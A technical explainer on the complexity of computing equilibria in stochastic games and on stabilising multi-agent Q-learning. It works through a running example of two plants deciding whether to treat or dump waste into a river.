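The fixed points of this map are exactly the Markov perfect equilibria. Suppose the two plants ignore the past and treat with probability p in each period. A plant that switched to dumping would save 1 whenever it would have treated, for an expected discounted total of 10p at γ = 0.9, so the map replaces p with p/(1 + 10p). Starting from p = 1, the probability of treating falls to 1/11, then 1/21, then 1/31, and approaches 0, the equilibrium in which both plants always dump.

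Applying the map repeatedly converges here, but it may not in general. The standard construction for finding a fixed point divides the space of policies into tiny cells and links neighbouring cells into paths. Every path end other than the known starting point lies in a cell whose policies the map barely changes, so finding an approximate equilibrium becomes an instance of the End of the Line problem.

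A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD.

### What hardness means for a particular game

A hardness result for a family of games describes how difficult the worst games in the family become as they grow. Particular games in the family can still be easy. The river game belongs to a PPAD-complete family, but its equilibria can be found with a few lines of algebra. Typical games in a hard family can be easy too. According to *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (2010), two-player games with random payoffs and alternating moves nearly always have a stationary equilibrium without randomisation that an algorithm can find in polynomial time.

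Checking a proposed equilibrium is also much easier than finding one, since it takes only one best-response computation per agent. A modeller can run a learning rule that isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium, then check whether it did.

Finding an equilibrium with a particular property can be harder than finding any equilibrium. An equilibrium always exists, so the search for one is very unlikely to be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as classic scheduling and logic problems. But an equilibrium that gives every player a good payoff may not exist. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) cites a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player, single-period game has an equilibrium in which neither player's payoff is negative. Deciding whether a stochastic game has an equilibrium without randomisation is PSPACE-hard, which most researchers believe is harder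 still.

### Markov perfect equilibrium

Approximating a Markov perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete in discounted games with finitely many states, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*. The problem is PPAD-hard because a stochastic game with one state and γ = 0 is a single-period game, and finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game is already PPAD-complete with two agents and many actions. Showing that the problem is still in PPAD with many states and discounting is harder. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, could not verify one step of that argument and gave two proofs of their own, which apply when 1/(1 − γ) and the required accuracy, 1/ε, grow at most polynomially with the game's size.

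The short argument doesn't work for turn-taking games, in which only one agent has a choice in each state, because with a single state that agent would pick the action with the highest reward. Turn-taking games with a known last period are also easy, because one can solve them backwards. But *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proved that stationary equilibria are PPAD-hard to approximate even with two agents taking turns, γ = 1/2 and an accuracy that stays constant as the game grows. Jin and colleagues independently proved hardness for every γ from 1/2 upwards. Their proof uses games in which the number of agents grows with the size of the game, but each agent controls only one state and has non-zero rewards in at most four states.

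Neither proof specifies the constant. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) puts it at about 0.0006 when average payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Stage costs on the river run from 1 to 5, so the equivalent there is about 0.0024 per period. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that gets every agent within 1 per cent of its best response, which would satisfy many modellers.

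Hansen and Nie also show that asking for an exact solution makes sense only for two agents who take turns. If all the numbers defining such a game are rational, at least one equilibrium has only rational probabilities. With three agents, the only stationary equilibrium may have irrational probabilities, which a program has to approximate.

### Why a shared signal doesn't make stationary equilibria easy

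In a single-period game, a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is much cheaper than a Nash equilibrium. The unknowns are the probabilities p(a) with which the mediator picks each joint action a, and the conditions are

Σₐ p(a) cᵢ(a) ≤ Σₐ p(a) cᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)

for every agent i and every action aᵢ′ that it might commit to instead. The costs are known numbers, so every condition is linear in p and a linear program finds a solution quickly. For the river played once, it returns mutual dumping, the only CCE.

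In a stochastic game, the mediator can draw a new joint action in every period, with probabilities p(a | s) that depend only on the current state. This is a stationary Markov CCE. It is more restrictive than a CCE in which the mediator draws complete policies once. Agent i's cost now satisfies

Vᵢ(s) = Σₐ p(a | s) [ cᵢ(s, a) + γ E Vᵢ(s′) ]

The continuation cost Vᵢ(s′) depends on the mediator's probabilities in later states, so the conditions contain products of unknowns and are no longer linear.

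In the river example with γ = 0.5, always dumping and grim trigger are both equilibria, with discounted costs of 8 and 4 per plant. Suppose a mediator follows their state-by-state average. After mutual treatment, it tosses a coin every period and tells both plants to treat or both to dump; after anything else, it tells both to dump. Following the mediator costs a plant 6.67, whereas committing to dump costs 6.5, so the average is not a CCE. Any set described by linear conditions contains the average of any two of its members, so no linear program in the p(a | s) can describe the stationary Markov CCEs. If the mediator instead tosses the coin only once, at the start, to choose which equilibrium both plants will follow permanently, following it costs 6 and the result is a CCE.

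Daskalakis and colleagues used the same turn-taking games to show that no fast algorithm, whether or not it uses a linear program, can find a stationary Markov CCE unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm. Only one agent acts in each state of these games, so the mediator has no other agent to coordinate it with, and every stationary Markov CCE amounts to a Nash equilibrium.

That proof left open whether the problem is hard only in games where correlation is useless. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is also hard in games where both agents affect the costs but only one, the controller, affects the next state. A CCE in these games can be truly correlated, but finding a stationary one is still PPAD-complete with two agents, two actions each, any fixed γ of at least 1/16, and constant accuracy.

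The proof turns a logic circuit into a game. Each variable in the circuit becomes a state in which both agents choose 0 or 1, and the action of one agent, the controller, determines the next state. The other agent incurs a cost of 1 whenever its action differs from the controller's, so it learns to copy. The controller incurs a cost of 1 whenever the other agent plays 0, so its own action affects its costs only through the next state. In the state for the output of a NOT gate, action 0 leads to the state for the gate's input, and action 1 leads to a dead end with an average cost of 1/2. If the input is 1, its state has an average cost of at most 19/64, so the controller prefers to go there and plays 0. If the input is 0, its state has an average cost of at least 45/64, so the controller plays 1. Two other gates work similarly, so any stationary CCE of the game gives values that satisfy the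 whole circuit. Finding such values is known to be PPAD-complete.

This result requires that no agent can gain by deviating, whatever the starting state. A weaker version of CCE rules out gains only on average over the starting state. Farina and colleagues prove hardness for this version without an extra conjecture only if the required accuracy tightens with the square of the number of states. At constant accuracy, their proof and that of Daskalakis and colleagues both rely on the PCP for PPAD conjecture, which holds that satisfying nearly all of a circuit's gates is as hard as satisfying all of them.

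### Plain repeated games

With two agents, finding an equilibrium of a repeated game is easier because the game has no physical state and the folk theorem gives it a huge number of equilibria. Littman and Stone's *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for agents who care about their long-run average payoff. The algorithm uses a linear program to solve a zero-sum game for the harshest punishment each agent can threaten the other with, then builds policies that a small finite machine can carry out. *A Polynomial-Time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* extends the approach to two-player stochastic games and looks for the fairest efficient outcome, which on the river is mutual treatment. A one-period gain from deviating has no weight in a long-run average, but it does under discounting.

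Borgs and colleagues first proved that with three agents, the harshest punishment is NP-hard to compute, even approximately, because two agents have to coordinate against the third without a shared signal. This doesn't rule out finding an equilibrium without computing that punishment, so they also proved a more general result. They start from any single-period game and add an onlooker, called the kibitzer. In each period the kibitzer names one player and an alternative action for that player, who pays the kibitzer whatever the alternative would have saved. If the alternative would have been worse, the kibitzer pays the player the difference. These payments replace all the original costs.

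In the river game, the kibitzer could name a plant that treats, suggest dumping and collect 1. A plant can avoid paying by playing a best response, and the kibitzer can avoid losses by suggesting what a player already does. All payments sum to zero, so in equilibrium everyone's expected total is zero. The kibitzer therefore can't have a profitable suggestion in any period, so the players must play a Nash equilibrium of the original game in every period. Any algorithm that solves the repeated game with three agents thus also solves single-period games with two. The result also covers approximate equilibria, provided that neither ε nor 1 − γ shrinks faster than an inverse power of the game's size. But it matters only if the single-period game is hard to solve. If a third plant joined the river and dumping still always saved a plant 1, dumping forever would remain an equilibrium and would be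 easy to find.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof but reject the conclusion. If it matters that equilibria are hard to compute, they argue, then the agents themselves must have limited computing power, and an equilibrium needs to withstand only those deviations that such agents could compute. They also let the agents remember private information. Under these assumptions, and if secure public-key encryption exists, they find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time:

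1. The agents repeat a fixed sequence of joint actions.
2. If one of them deviates, the others use their next actions as zeros and ones to exchange encryption keys, and one of them sends the rest a secret random number.
3. From that number they all generate the same random-looking sequence, and use it to coordinate a punishment that the deviator can't predict.

The public moves thus carry a private signal, so the harshest punishment can again be found with a linear program. A second version makes the threats credible by using shorter punishments and changing the key often.

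The theorem also assumes extremely patient agents. One lemma in the proof requires 1 − γ to be below a bound that shrinks as the game grows. For three agents with two actions each, costs that span a range of 4 and an accuracy of 0.1, γ must be above about 0.99992. This condition is sufficient and probably much stricter than necessary, but the theorem gives no guarantee at γ = 0.9.

### What the hardness results assume

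Most of these results assume only that PPAD has no fast algorithm. They include the results for Markov perfect equilibrium, turn-taking games, and stationary CCE when no agent may gain from any state. Borgs and colleagues' result on three agents makes the slightly stronger assumption that PPAD has no fast randomized algorithm either, and their result on punishments assumes P ≠ NP. The result for the weaker version of CCE at constant accuracy assumes the PCP conjecture.

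None of them relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. An algorithm found in October 2026 refuted it, so hardness claims elsewhere in the literature that rely on it have lost their support. P versus NP is still open (Computational Complexity, *Another Step Towards Optiland*, 2026). If P = NP, PPAD problems have fast algorithms, but they could also have them if P ≠ NP, so the hardness of PPAD is a less certain assumption than P ≠ NP.

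### Cheaper targets

**Policies that change with time.** If the mediator's probabilities may depend on the date as well as the state, one can cut the game off after about ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ) periods, because later costs add little to the discounted total. That is 46 periods at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, with costs scaled to one period and a range of 1. A linear program finds a CCE in each state of the last period. One then works backward, adding the discounted costs of each period's CCE to the stage costs of the period before and solving again. The continuation costs are known numbers at each step, so the equilibrium conditions stay linear. V-learning finds a CCE efficiently from play alone, but its policies also depend on the history.

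The agents need to know which period they are in and to observe a shared signal, and the shortcut may miss the equilibrium that the modeller cares about. In the river example, cooperation unravels from the last period, so the shortcut returns dumping in every period, which costs twice as much as treating. The shortcut also doesn't make Nash equilibria easy to compute when agents move simultaneously, because each step would require a Nash equilibrium of a single-period game. Jin and colleagues show that it does make them easy to compute when agents take turns.

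**A signal at the start.** If only one agent controls the transitions, the agents can quickly reach a CCE with no-regret learning, where each agent's average cost approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Farina and colleagues point out that this CCE is a distribution over complete stationary policies, like the coin tossed once on the river, so the agents have to share one random draw at the start and keep to the policies it selects.

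**Risk-averse agents who make mistakes.** Mazumdar and co-authors proposed the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium in 2025. In one common version, restated here in costs, agent i chooses its action probabilities πᵢ to minimise

(1/τ) log E[ exp(τ cᵢ(πᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) ] + (1/λ) Σₐ πᵢ(a) log πᵢ(a)

The expectation is over the other agents' actions. The first term gives bad outcomes extra weight. At τ = 1, equally likely losses of 1 and 4 count as 3.36 instead of their average, 2.5. The second term penalises predictable behaviour, and λ has the same role as in the exp(−λQ) rule of the homotopy method. As τ falls to zero and λ grows without limit, the equilibrium becomes a Nash equilibrium.

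With enough risk aversion and enough randomness, no-regret learning finds this equilibrium efficiently. The proof gives each agent an imaginary adversary that distorts its forecast of the others, and then uses a CCE of the enlarged game. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) extends the concept to finite-horizon Markov games with large state spaces. It also proves that small errors in estimated payoffs change the resulting policies only slightly. Nash equilibria lack this guarantee. If dumping saved a plant almost nothing, a tiny error could switch its best response from dumping to treating, whereas under the robust equilibrium the probability of each would stay close to one half.

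On the river, dumping saves a plant 1 whatever its neighbour does, so risk aversion changes nothing. At λ = 1 each plant dumps 73 per cent of the time. Its expected cost is 3.46 per period, and it could save 0.27 by always dumping. The plants do better than in the Nash equilibrium of the single-period game, but only because each plant's mistakes benefit the other.

| Target | Price | What the agents need or give up | Cost per period on the river, γ = 0.9 |
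| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markov perfect equilibrium | PPAD-complete | Nothing extra | 2 or 4 with one period of memory |
| Stationary Markov CCE | PPAD-complete, even with one controller | A new shared signal in every period | 2 and 4 are both possible |
| Time-varying Markov CCE, solved backwards | Polynomial | A clock and a shared signal | 4 |
| Nash equilibrium with threats, two agents | Polynomial for long-run averages | Memory of past actions | 2, if the target is the fairest outcome |
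| Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium | Polynomial with enough risk aversion and randomness | Exact best responses | 3.46 at λ = 1 |

The two plants have no mediator and only four states, so Markov perfect equilibrium is the natural target, and the worst-case difficulty of computing one is irrelevant. In a game too large to solve exactly, a time-varying CCE makes sense if something like a regulator's public announcement can supply the signal and if cooperation doesn't depend on the game having no last period. Quantal response suits a model of people or programs that make mistakes. If none of these fits, the modeller can still aim for a Markov perfect equilibrium with a learning rule that has no general guarantee, and measure how far each agent's policy is from a best response.

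## Keeping the learning problem stable while every agent learns

Many learning rules for games are adaptations of Q-learning, which finds a best response as long as the agent's environment doesn't change. When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment keeps changing because it includes the other agents' policies. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem. Most remedies are guaranteed to work only in certain kinds of game, and some have no guarantee at all.

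### The Q-learning update

Agent i keeps a table with an estimate of Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) for every state and action, starting from any guess. Suppose it takes action aᵢ in state s, pays a cost c and reaches state s′. It then updates that one entry:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + α [ c + γ min Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′) ]

The expression in brackets, the target, is a single sample of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The step size, or learning rate, α lies between 0 and 1 and determines how far the estimate moves towards the target.

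Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, build on a standard result for a single agent. Its estimates converge to the correct Q-values with probability 1 if four things hold:

1. The environment is fixed, so an action in a given state always has the same expected cost and the same probabilities for the next state.
2. The Bellman operator, which applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to a whole table, shrinks errors to at most γ times their size.
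3. The agent keeps trying every action in every state, which requires some exploration.
4. The step sizes decrease at the right speed: their sum is infinite, but the sum of their squares is finite. A step of 1/n at the nth update of an entry satisfies both.

To see why this works, suppose the largest error in the table is 10 and γ is 0.9. Leaving chance aside, every target is within 9 of the correct value, because its only error is in the second term, which γ multiplies. Once the agent has updated every entry often enough, the largest error is close to 9. The same reasoning applies again, so the error keeps shrinking towards zero. Chance still makes individual targets too high or too low, but the decreasing steps average this out. If the steps had a finite sum, the agent might never fully correct a bad initial guess.

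### What fails when several agents learn

With several learners, the environment is no longer fixed. As Albrecht and colleagues explain, the others' policies become part of the transition probabilities that agent i experiences:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)

The sum is over the other agents' actions. The game fixes P, but π₋ᵢ changes whenever another agent learns. What the others have learned depends on the whole history of play, so the current state no longer contains everything that matters for agent i's future.

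For any fixed policies π₋ᵢ of the other agents, the Bellman operator still shrinks the error in agent i's Q-values by a factor of γ, but the correct Q-values change when π₋ᵢ does. Agents can still explore, although the others' behaviour now affects how often each state comes up. Decreasing step sizes can do harm because they give old data, collected under the others' earlier policies, as much or nearly as much weight as new data.

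For example, suppose a plant on the river has learned against a neighbour that uses grim trigger. Following a round in which both plants treated, its Q-values are 20 for treating and 37 for dumping. The neighbour then switches to always dumping, which moves the target for treating to 41 and the correct value for dumping to 40. The target for treating has more than doubled and the better action has changed, although the river and the plant's own policy are the same as before. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that this instability invalidates the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms.

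If the plant had already updated the value of treating 1,000 times with steps of 1/n, it would need about 4,250 updates with the new target before its estimate passed 37 and it stopped treating in that state. With a constant step of 0.15, it would need 11. Even 11 updates could take a while, because the plants return to mutual treatment only when the neighbour, which otherwise always dumps, explores.

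Constant steps cause the opposite problem: the plant may react to chance. Suppose both plants use win-stay, lose-shift, and α is 0.15. After mutual treatment, the Q-values are 20 for treating and 20.8 for dumping. Now the neighbour dumps once, just to explore. The plant, which treated, pays 5 and reaches a state worth 22, so its target is 5 + 0.9·22 = 24.8. Its estimate for treating rises to

0.85·20 + 0.15·24.8 = 20.72

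This is still below 20.8. A second exploratory dump soon afterwards raises the estimate to about 21.3, so the plant now prefers to dump, even though its neighbour's policy never changed.

A second stray dump can reverse the plant's choice even after 130 periods of mutual treatment, because the estimate recovers slowly. When both plants treat again after the first stray dump, the next target is 2 + 0.9·20.72 = 20.65. This is only slightly below the estimate of 20.72 because the target includes 0.9 times that estimate, so each such update removes only 1.5 per cent of the error. Once the choice reverses, the change spreads to the neighbour. The plant dumps whenever both have treated, the neighbour loses 5 each time, and after two such losses the neighbour's estimate is also about 21.3.

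With a step size of 0.01, it would take 19 stray dumps in quick succession to reverse the choice. But the plant would need 165 updates instead of 11 to react to a neighbour that really had switched from grim trigger to always dumping. No step size solves both problems, since a single agent can't tell from a few costs whether its neighbour is exploring or has a new policy.

### How this differs from single-agent learning

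A single learner's target also moves, as Albrecht and colleagues note, because it contains the agent's own estimates. But in a fixed environment the correct Q-values are fixed too, and the target stabilizes as the estimates approach them.

A single agent's environment may also change, for instance if the floor under a walking robot becomes slippery. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from the multi-agent problem, where the other agents' learning causes the change. A neighbouring plant may start dumping because the first plant did, whereas the floor doesn't respond to what the robot learns.

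Some modellers accept the problem and let every agent run a single-agent algorithm, an approach called independent learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as simple and scalable, with strong results in some cooperative and competitive tasks. However, it can fail to converge. Arslan and Yüksel cite a small game, due to Shapley, in which Q-learners oscillate persistently.

### Letting one agent learn at a time

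The most direct remedy is for the agents to take turns learning. One agent runs Q-learning until its estimates settle, while all the others hold their policies fixed. It then switches to the best response it has found and keeps that policy fixed while the next agent learns. The single-agent convergence result applies to every turn, and if no policy changes in a full round, the policies are an equilibrium, up to estimation error. However, the agents need an agreed order and can't learn in parallel.

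The rounds may also never end. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to rock is paper, to paper is scissors, and to scissors is rock. Arslan and Yüksel call a game weakly acyclic if, from any set of deterministic policies, the agents can reach an equilibrium by switching to best responses one agent at a time. Every game in which the agents have identical costs and discount factors is weakly acyclic.

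The river game with one period of memory also qualifies at γ = 0.9. Suppose plant 1 starts with tit-for-tat. Plant 2's best response is to always treat, plant 1's best response to that is to always dump, and plant 2 then always dumps too. These best responses raise both plants' costs from 20 to 40. Of plant 1's 16 possible starting policies, 13 lead to permanent dumping in this way. Two lead to win-stay, lose-shift, and grim trigger leads only to itself.

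### Freezing policies during exploration phases

Arslan and Yüksel let all agents learn at the same time but change their policies only at agreed dates:

1. Each agent keeps a deterministic policy for a phase of T periods, apart from taking a random action with a small probability.
2. During the phase, it runs ordinary Q-learning on its own costs.
3. At the end, it keeps its policy if every action in it is within a small tolerance of the best. Otherwise it switches to a best response with some probability, and stays with its old policy with the remaining probability, called inertia.
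4. It restarts the count that determines its step sizes, and a new phase begins.

The agents don't need to observe each other's actions or even know that other agents exist. Each one faces a fixed environment within a phase, so its Q-values become accurate if the phase is long enough.

Inertia, the probability that an agent keeps its current action when it would otherwise switch, prevents cycles caused by agents switching at the same time. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) gives an example in which two agents want to choose the same action. If they start with different actions and both switch, their actions still differ, and this can go on forever. With an inertia of one half, there is an even chance in each phase that exactly one of them switches, which makes their actions match.

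In weakly acyclic games, if the phases are long enough, the probability that the policies are at an equilibrium eventually stays as close to 1 as desired. If the phases also grow fast enough, the policies converge with probability 1. Arslan and Yüksel tested the method on a prisoner's dilemma in which both agents see a signal of whether they both cooperated last period. The signal is wrong 30 per cent of the time. They ran 1,000 policy updates from each of 16 starting points. The policies were at an equilibrium 26 per cent of the time with phases of 10 periods, 78 per cent with 50, 93 per cent with 100 and 99 per cent with 1,000.

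This game has two equilibria, one with cooperation and one without. With phases of 1,000 periods, the policies matched those of an error-free version of the process only 69 per cent of the time. The policies were nearly always at an equilibrium, so estimation errors must often have affected which one they reached.

The theorem's conditions are much stricter than the settings of this simulation, in which agents explored in one period in ten. The tolerance must be smaller than the smallest non-zero difference between two Q-values in the same state, which is 0.8 on the river. With a tolerance of 0.4, the neighbour's exploration must shift every Q-value by less than 0.2. Against grim trigger, a single stray dump moves play from a state worth 20 to one worth 40, so each plant could explore in only about one period in 500. The phases would then have to be long enough for every state and action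 to come up many times at that rate. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a modeller can reasonably start with more exploration and check the result.

*Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) relaxes the requirement of agreed dates by letting each agent choose its own phase lengths, as long as the longest phase is at most a fixed multiple of the shortest. Other agents may now switch policies in the middle of an agent's phase, so the paper replaces the decreasing step sizes with small constant ones, which discard outdated data faster. It proves a similar high-probability guarantee for weakly acyclic games, provided the phases are long relative to the step sizes.

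Other successors change how agents choose their next policy. In the 2021 version by Yongacoglu and colleagues, each agent compares its estimated costs with its lowest from recent phases and tries random policies more often if they are higher. With high probability, the agents reach a best joint policy in common interest games, where some joint policies are best for everyone. The river isn't such a game, because each plant would most like to dump while the other treats. *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) gives convergence guarantees for symmetric games with any number of agents. Its agents search at random until they are close to a best response, and then stop.

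### Learning values and policies at different speeds

Instead of freezing policies completely, agents can change them slowly. Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, have each agent update its Q-values with relatively large steps and move its policy a little towards the action that currently looks best:

πᵢ ← (1 − β) πᵢ + β · (best action under the current Qᵢ)

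The policy step size β shrinks faster than the Q-value step size α, so the policies eventually stay almost constant while the Q-values update. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that if the fast process would converge for every fixed value of the slow one, one can analyse the slow process as if the fast one had converged at every step.

Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the policies converge with probability 1 to the set of stationary Nash equilibria in Markov potential games. In these games, whenever one agent changes its policy, its cost and a function common to all agents change by the same amount.

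*Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reverses this order for two agents with opposite interests. Each agent keeps a fast estimate of its Q-values and a slow estimate v(s) of each state's value. It uses v(s′) in the target instead of the lowest current Q-value, and derives its policy from the fast estimates through a rule similar to exp(−λQ). Because v is almost constant, the agents effectively play a fixed single-period game in each state, and such rules converge in zero-sum games. As v slowly updates, the process approximates Shapley's iteration. The paper proves convergence to a Nash equilibrium even though neither agent observes the other's actions. *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) extends the two-speed approach to Q-values that are linear functions of given features, and shows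 that the number of samples required is polynomial.

The modeller therefore has to know the kind of game before choosing which part should be slow. The river game with one period of memory fits neither theorem. It isn't zero-sum, and a loop of strategy changes shows that it has no potential. The loop starts with plant 1 always treating and plant 2 using grim trigger. Plant 1 switches to always dumping, then plant 2 switches to always dumping, then plant 1 returns to always treating, and finally plant 2 returns to grim trigger. The switching plant's cost changes by +17, −1, +10 and +10. If the game had a potential, these changes would sum to zero, but they sum to 36.

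Updating the Q-values and the policy at different speeds also makes learning slow. If the Q-value step size α shrinks as n^−0.6 and the policy step size β as n^−0.9, then after a million updates β is about 0.000004, 63 times smaller than α.

### Training with access to the others' actions

If the agents train in a simulator, the modeller can show each of them what the others did. Agent i can then estimate a value Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every joint action. Given the state and the joint action, the stage cost and the probabilities of the next state no longer depend on anyone's policy.

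This eliminates the false alarm in the win-stay, lose-shift example. After mutual treatment, a plant's values are 20 if both treat again, 24.8 if only its neighbour dumps, 20.8 if only the plant itself dumps and 22 if both dump. When the neighbour dumps to explore, the plant updates only the entry that is already 24.8. To choose an action, it weights the entries by how often it expects its neighbour to dump. Treating remains better as long as it expects dumping less than 22 per cent of the time.

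The value of the next state still depends on everyone's future policies, so the target can still move. The agent must forecast the others' play, and some learning rules do this by solving for an equilibrium in each state. The table also grows quickly with the number of agents. Albrecht and colleagues point out that with six actions each, three agents have 216 joint actions and five have 7,776.

In central learning, a single learner chooses all the actions. This removes the non-stationarity caused by other learners, but the learner needs a single cost to minimise. If all agents have the same cost, the learner finds the best joint policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning. On the river, a learner that minimised the plants' summed cost would treat in every state, which isn't an equilibrium.

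Central learning can also be slower. Albrecht and colleagues compared it with independent Q-learning in a game where two agents collect two items on a grid, one of which requires both agents. The central learner had to explore 36 joint actions in each state, while each independent learner had only six. Both methods learned the optimal policy, but the independent learners solved the task sooner.

### Limiting old data in replay memory

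Learners that use neural networks often store past transitions in a replay memory and train on random samples from it. This makes better use of each observation, but in a game the old transitions reflect the other agents' old policies. If the memory holds the last 10,000 periods and another agent changes its policy, 90 per cent of the data still reflect the old policy 1,000 periods later.

*A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists several responses, including switching off replay and keeping only recent transitions. However, according to *Policy as Data* (2026), which studies a single agent, a short window of transitions makes estimates noisier, while a long one can bias them towards older policies.

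*Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) tested memories of 1 to 1,000,000 transitions on a simulated walking robot. The floor friction changed every 2 million steps, and each setting had 60 runs. A smaller memory helped somewhat, but performance did not improve steadily as the memory shrank, and no size matched a method that learned from each transition once and stored nothing. The robot was the only learner, so the test doesn't show how much a smaller memory would help when the changes come from other agents.

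*Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposes two ways to keep old data useful. One is importance sampling, which multiplies the weight of a stored transition by

π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) now / π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) when stored

If the neighbour used to treat with probability 0.9 and now does so with probability 0.3, a record of it treating gets a weight of 1/3 and a record of it dumping gets a weight of 7. Computing these weights requires the other agents' policies during training, and a few large weights can make the estimates erratic. The other method adds a "fingerprint" to each transition that indicates its age, so the network can learn different values for different stages of training. Both methods made replay work with several agents in a StarCraft combat task, but neither guarantees convergence to an equilibrium.

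### Patience and the effective horizon

All these remedies take longer when the agents are more patient. The agents' effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 10 periods at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

*Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) shows that the number of samples Q-learning needs for a given accuracy grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁴ in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 can therefore require 10,000 times as many samples, or 100 times as many if the permitted error grows in proportion to the total discounted cost. These results are for a single agent in a fixed environment, so with several learners they apply at best to each turn or phase in which the other agents' policies are held fixed.

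The delay in the river example arises because, while both plants keep treating, each update with step size α removes only a share α(1 − γ) of the error in the value of treating. With α = 0.15, halving the error takes 46 updates at γ = 0.9 and 462 at γ = 0.99.

Steps of 1/n, the textbook choice, are much worse. The error then shrinks roughly as n^−(1−γ), so to halve it the plant must multiply its number of updates by 2^(1/(1−γ)), which is 1,024 at γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99. Li and colleagues avoid this exponential growth in their bound by using either small constant steps or steps of 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n). With the latter, doubling the number of updates eventually halves the error.

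More patience also makes some choices harder to distinguish. Under win-stay, lose-shift, after mutual treatment, treating beats dumping by 2γ − 1. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases this margin only from 0.8 to 0.98, but increases the total cost from 20 to 200. The margin therefore falls from 4 per cent of the total to about 0.5 per cent, so a frozen phase that is long enough at γ = 0.9 may be far too short at γ = 0.99.

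## Choosing a learning rule for a small game

A learning rule specifies what an agent records and how each observation changes its policy. In a small game, the values and probabilities fit in tables, so the rules differ mainly in what an agent has to observe, how much it computes each period, and which equilibria it can reach.

### Independent Q-learning

Each agent applies the Q-learning update to a table of its own actions and takes the action with the lowest Q-value, except when it occasionally explores. It needs to observe only the state and its own cost. On the river with one period of memory, a plant stores eight numbers, and its main computation each period is comparing two of them to find the smaller.

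If both plants' tables settle at accurate values, each policy is a best response to the other from every state, so the pair is a Markov perfect equilibrium. Learning can settle at any of the river game's three deterministic equilibria. *Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games* (Medhin, Papanicolaou and Zrida, 2023) points out that Q-learners may settle on policies that depend on the state even when the costs don't, which it calls spurious state dependence. This dependence is useful in the river game because both cooperative equilibria require the plants to react to last period's actions.

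The Q-tables may also never settle. *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics* analyses Q-learning with occasional random exploration in all games with two agents and two actions each. In many of these games the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, but in some their behaviour stays chaotic and earns them more on average than any Nash equilibrium would. A greedy choice also can't represent an equilibrium that requires an agent to randomise, because it puts all the probability on one action.

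### Q-learning over joint actions

In the main alternative, the table has an entry for every joint action a, and the update is

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ cᵢ + γ Vᵢ(s′) ]

Agent i can't set Vᵢ(s′) to its lowest Q-value in state s′, because the other agents may not play their part of the joint action that gives this value. In the usual remedy, which Albrecht and colleagues describe, the rule treats all the agents' Q-values in s′ as the costs of a one-period game, called the stage game. It solves this game and uses agent i's expected cost in the solution as Vᵢ(s′).

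Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced the version for two agents with opposite interests, minimax-Q. In costs, its value is

V(s) = min over π of max over o of Σₐ π(a) Q(s, a, o)

where a is the agent's own action, o is the opponent's action, and π is a probability distribution over the agent's own actions. A linear program finds the best π. The agent has to observe the opponent's actions but not its costs, which are the negative of its own. The estimates converge to the unique value of the game if the agents keep trying every joint action in every state and the step sizes decrease suitably. The drawback is that the agent has to solve a linear program in every period.

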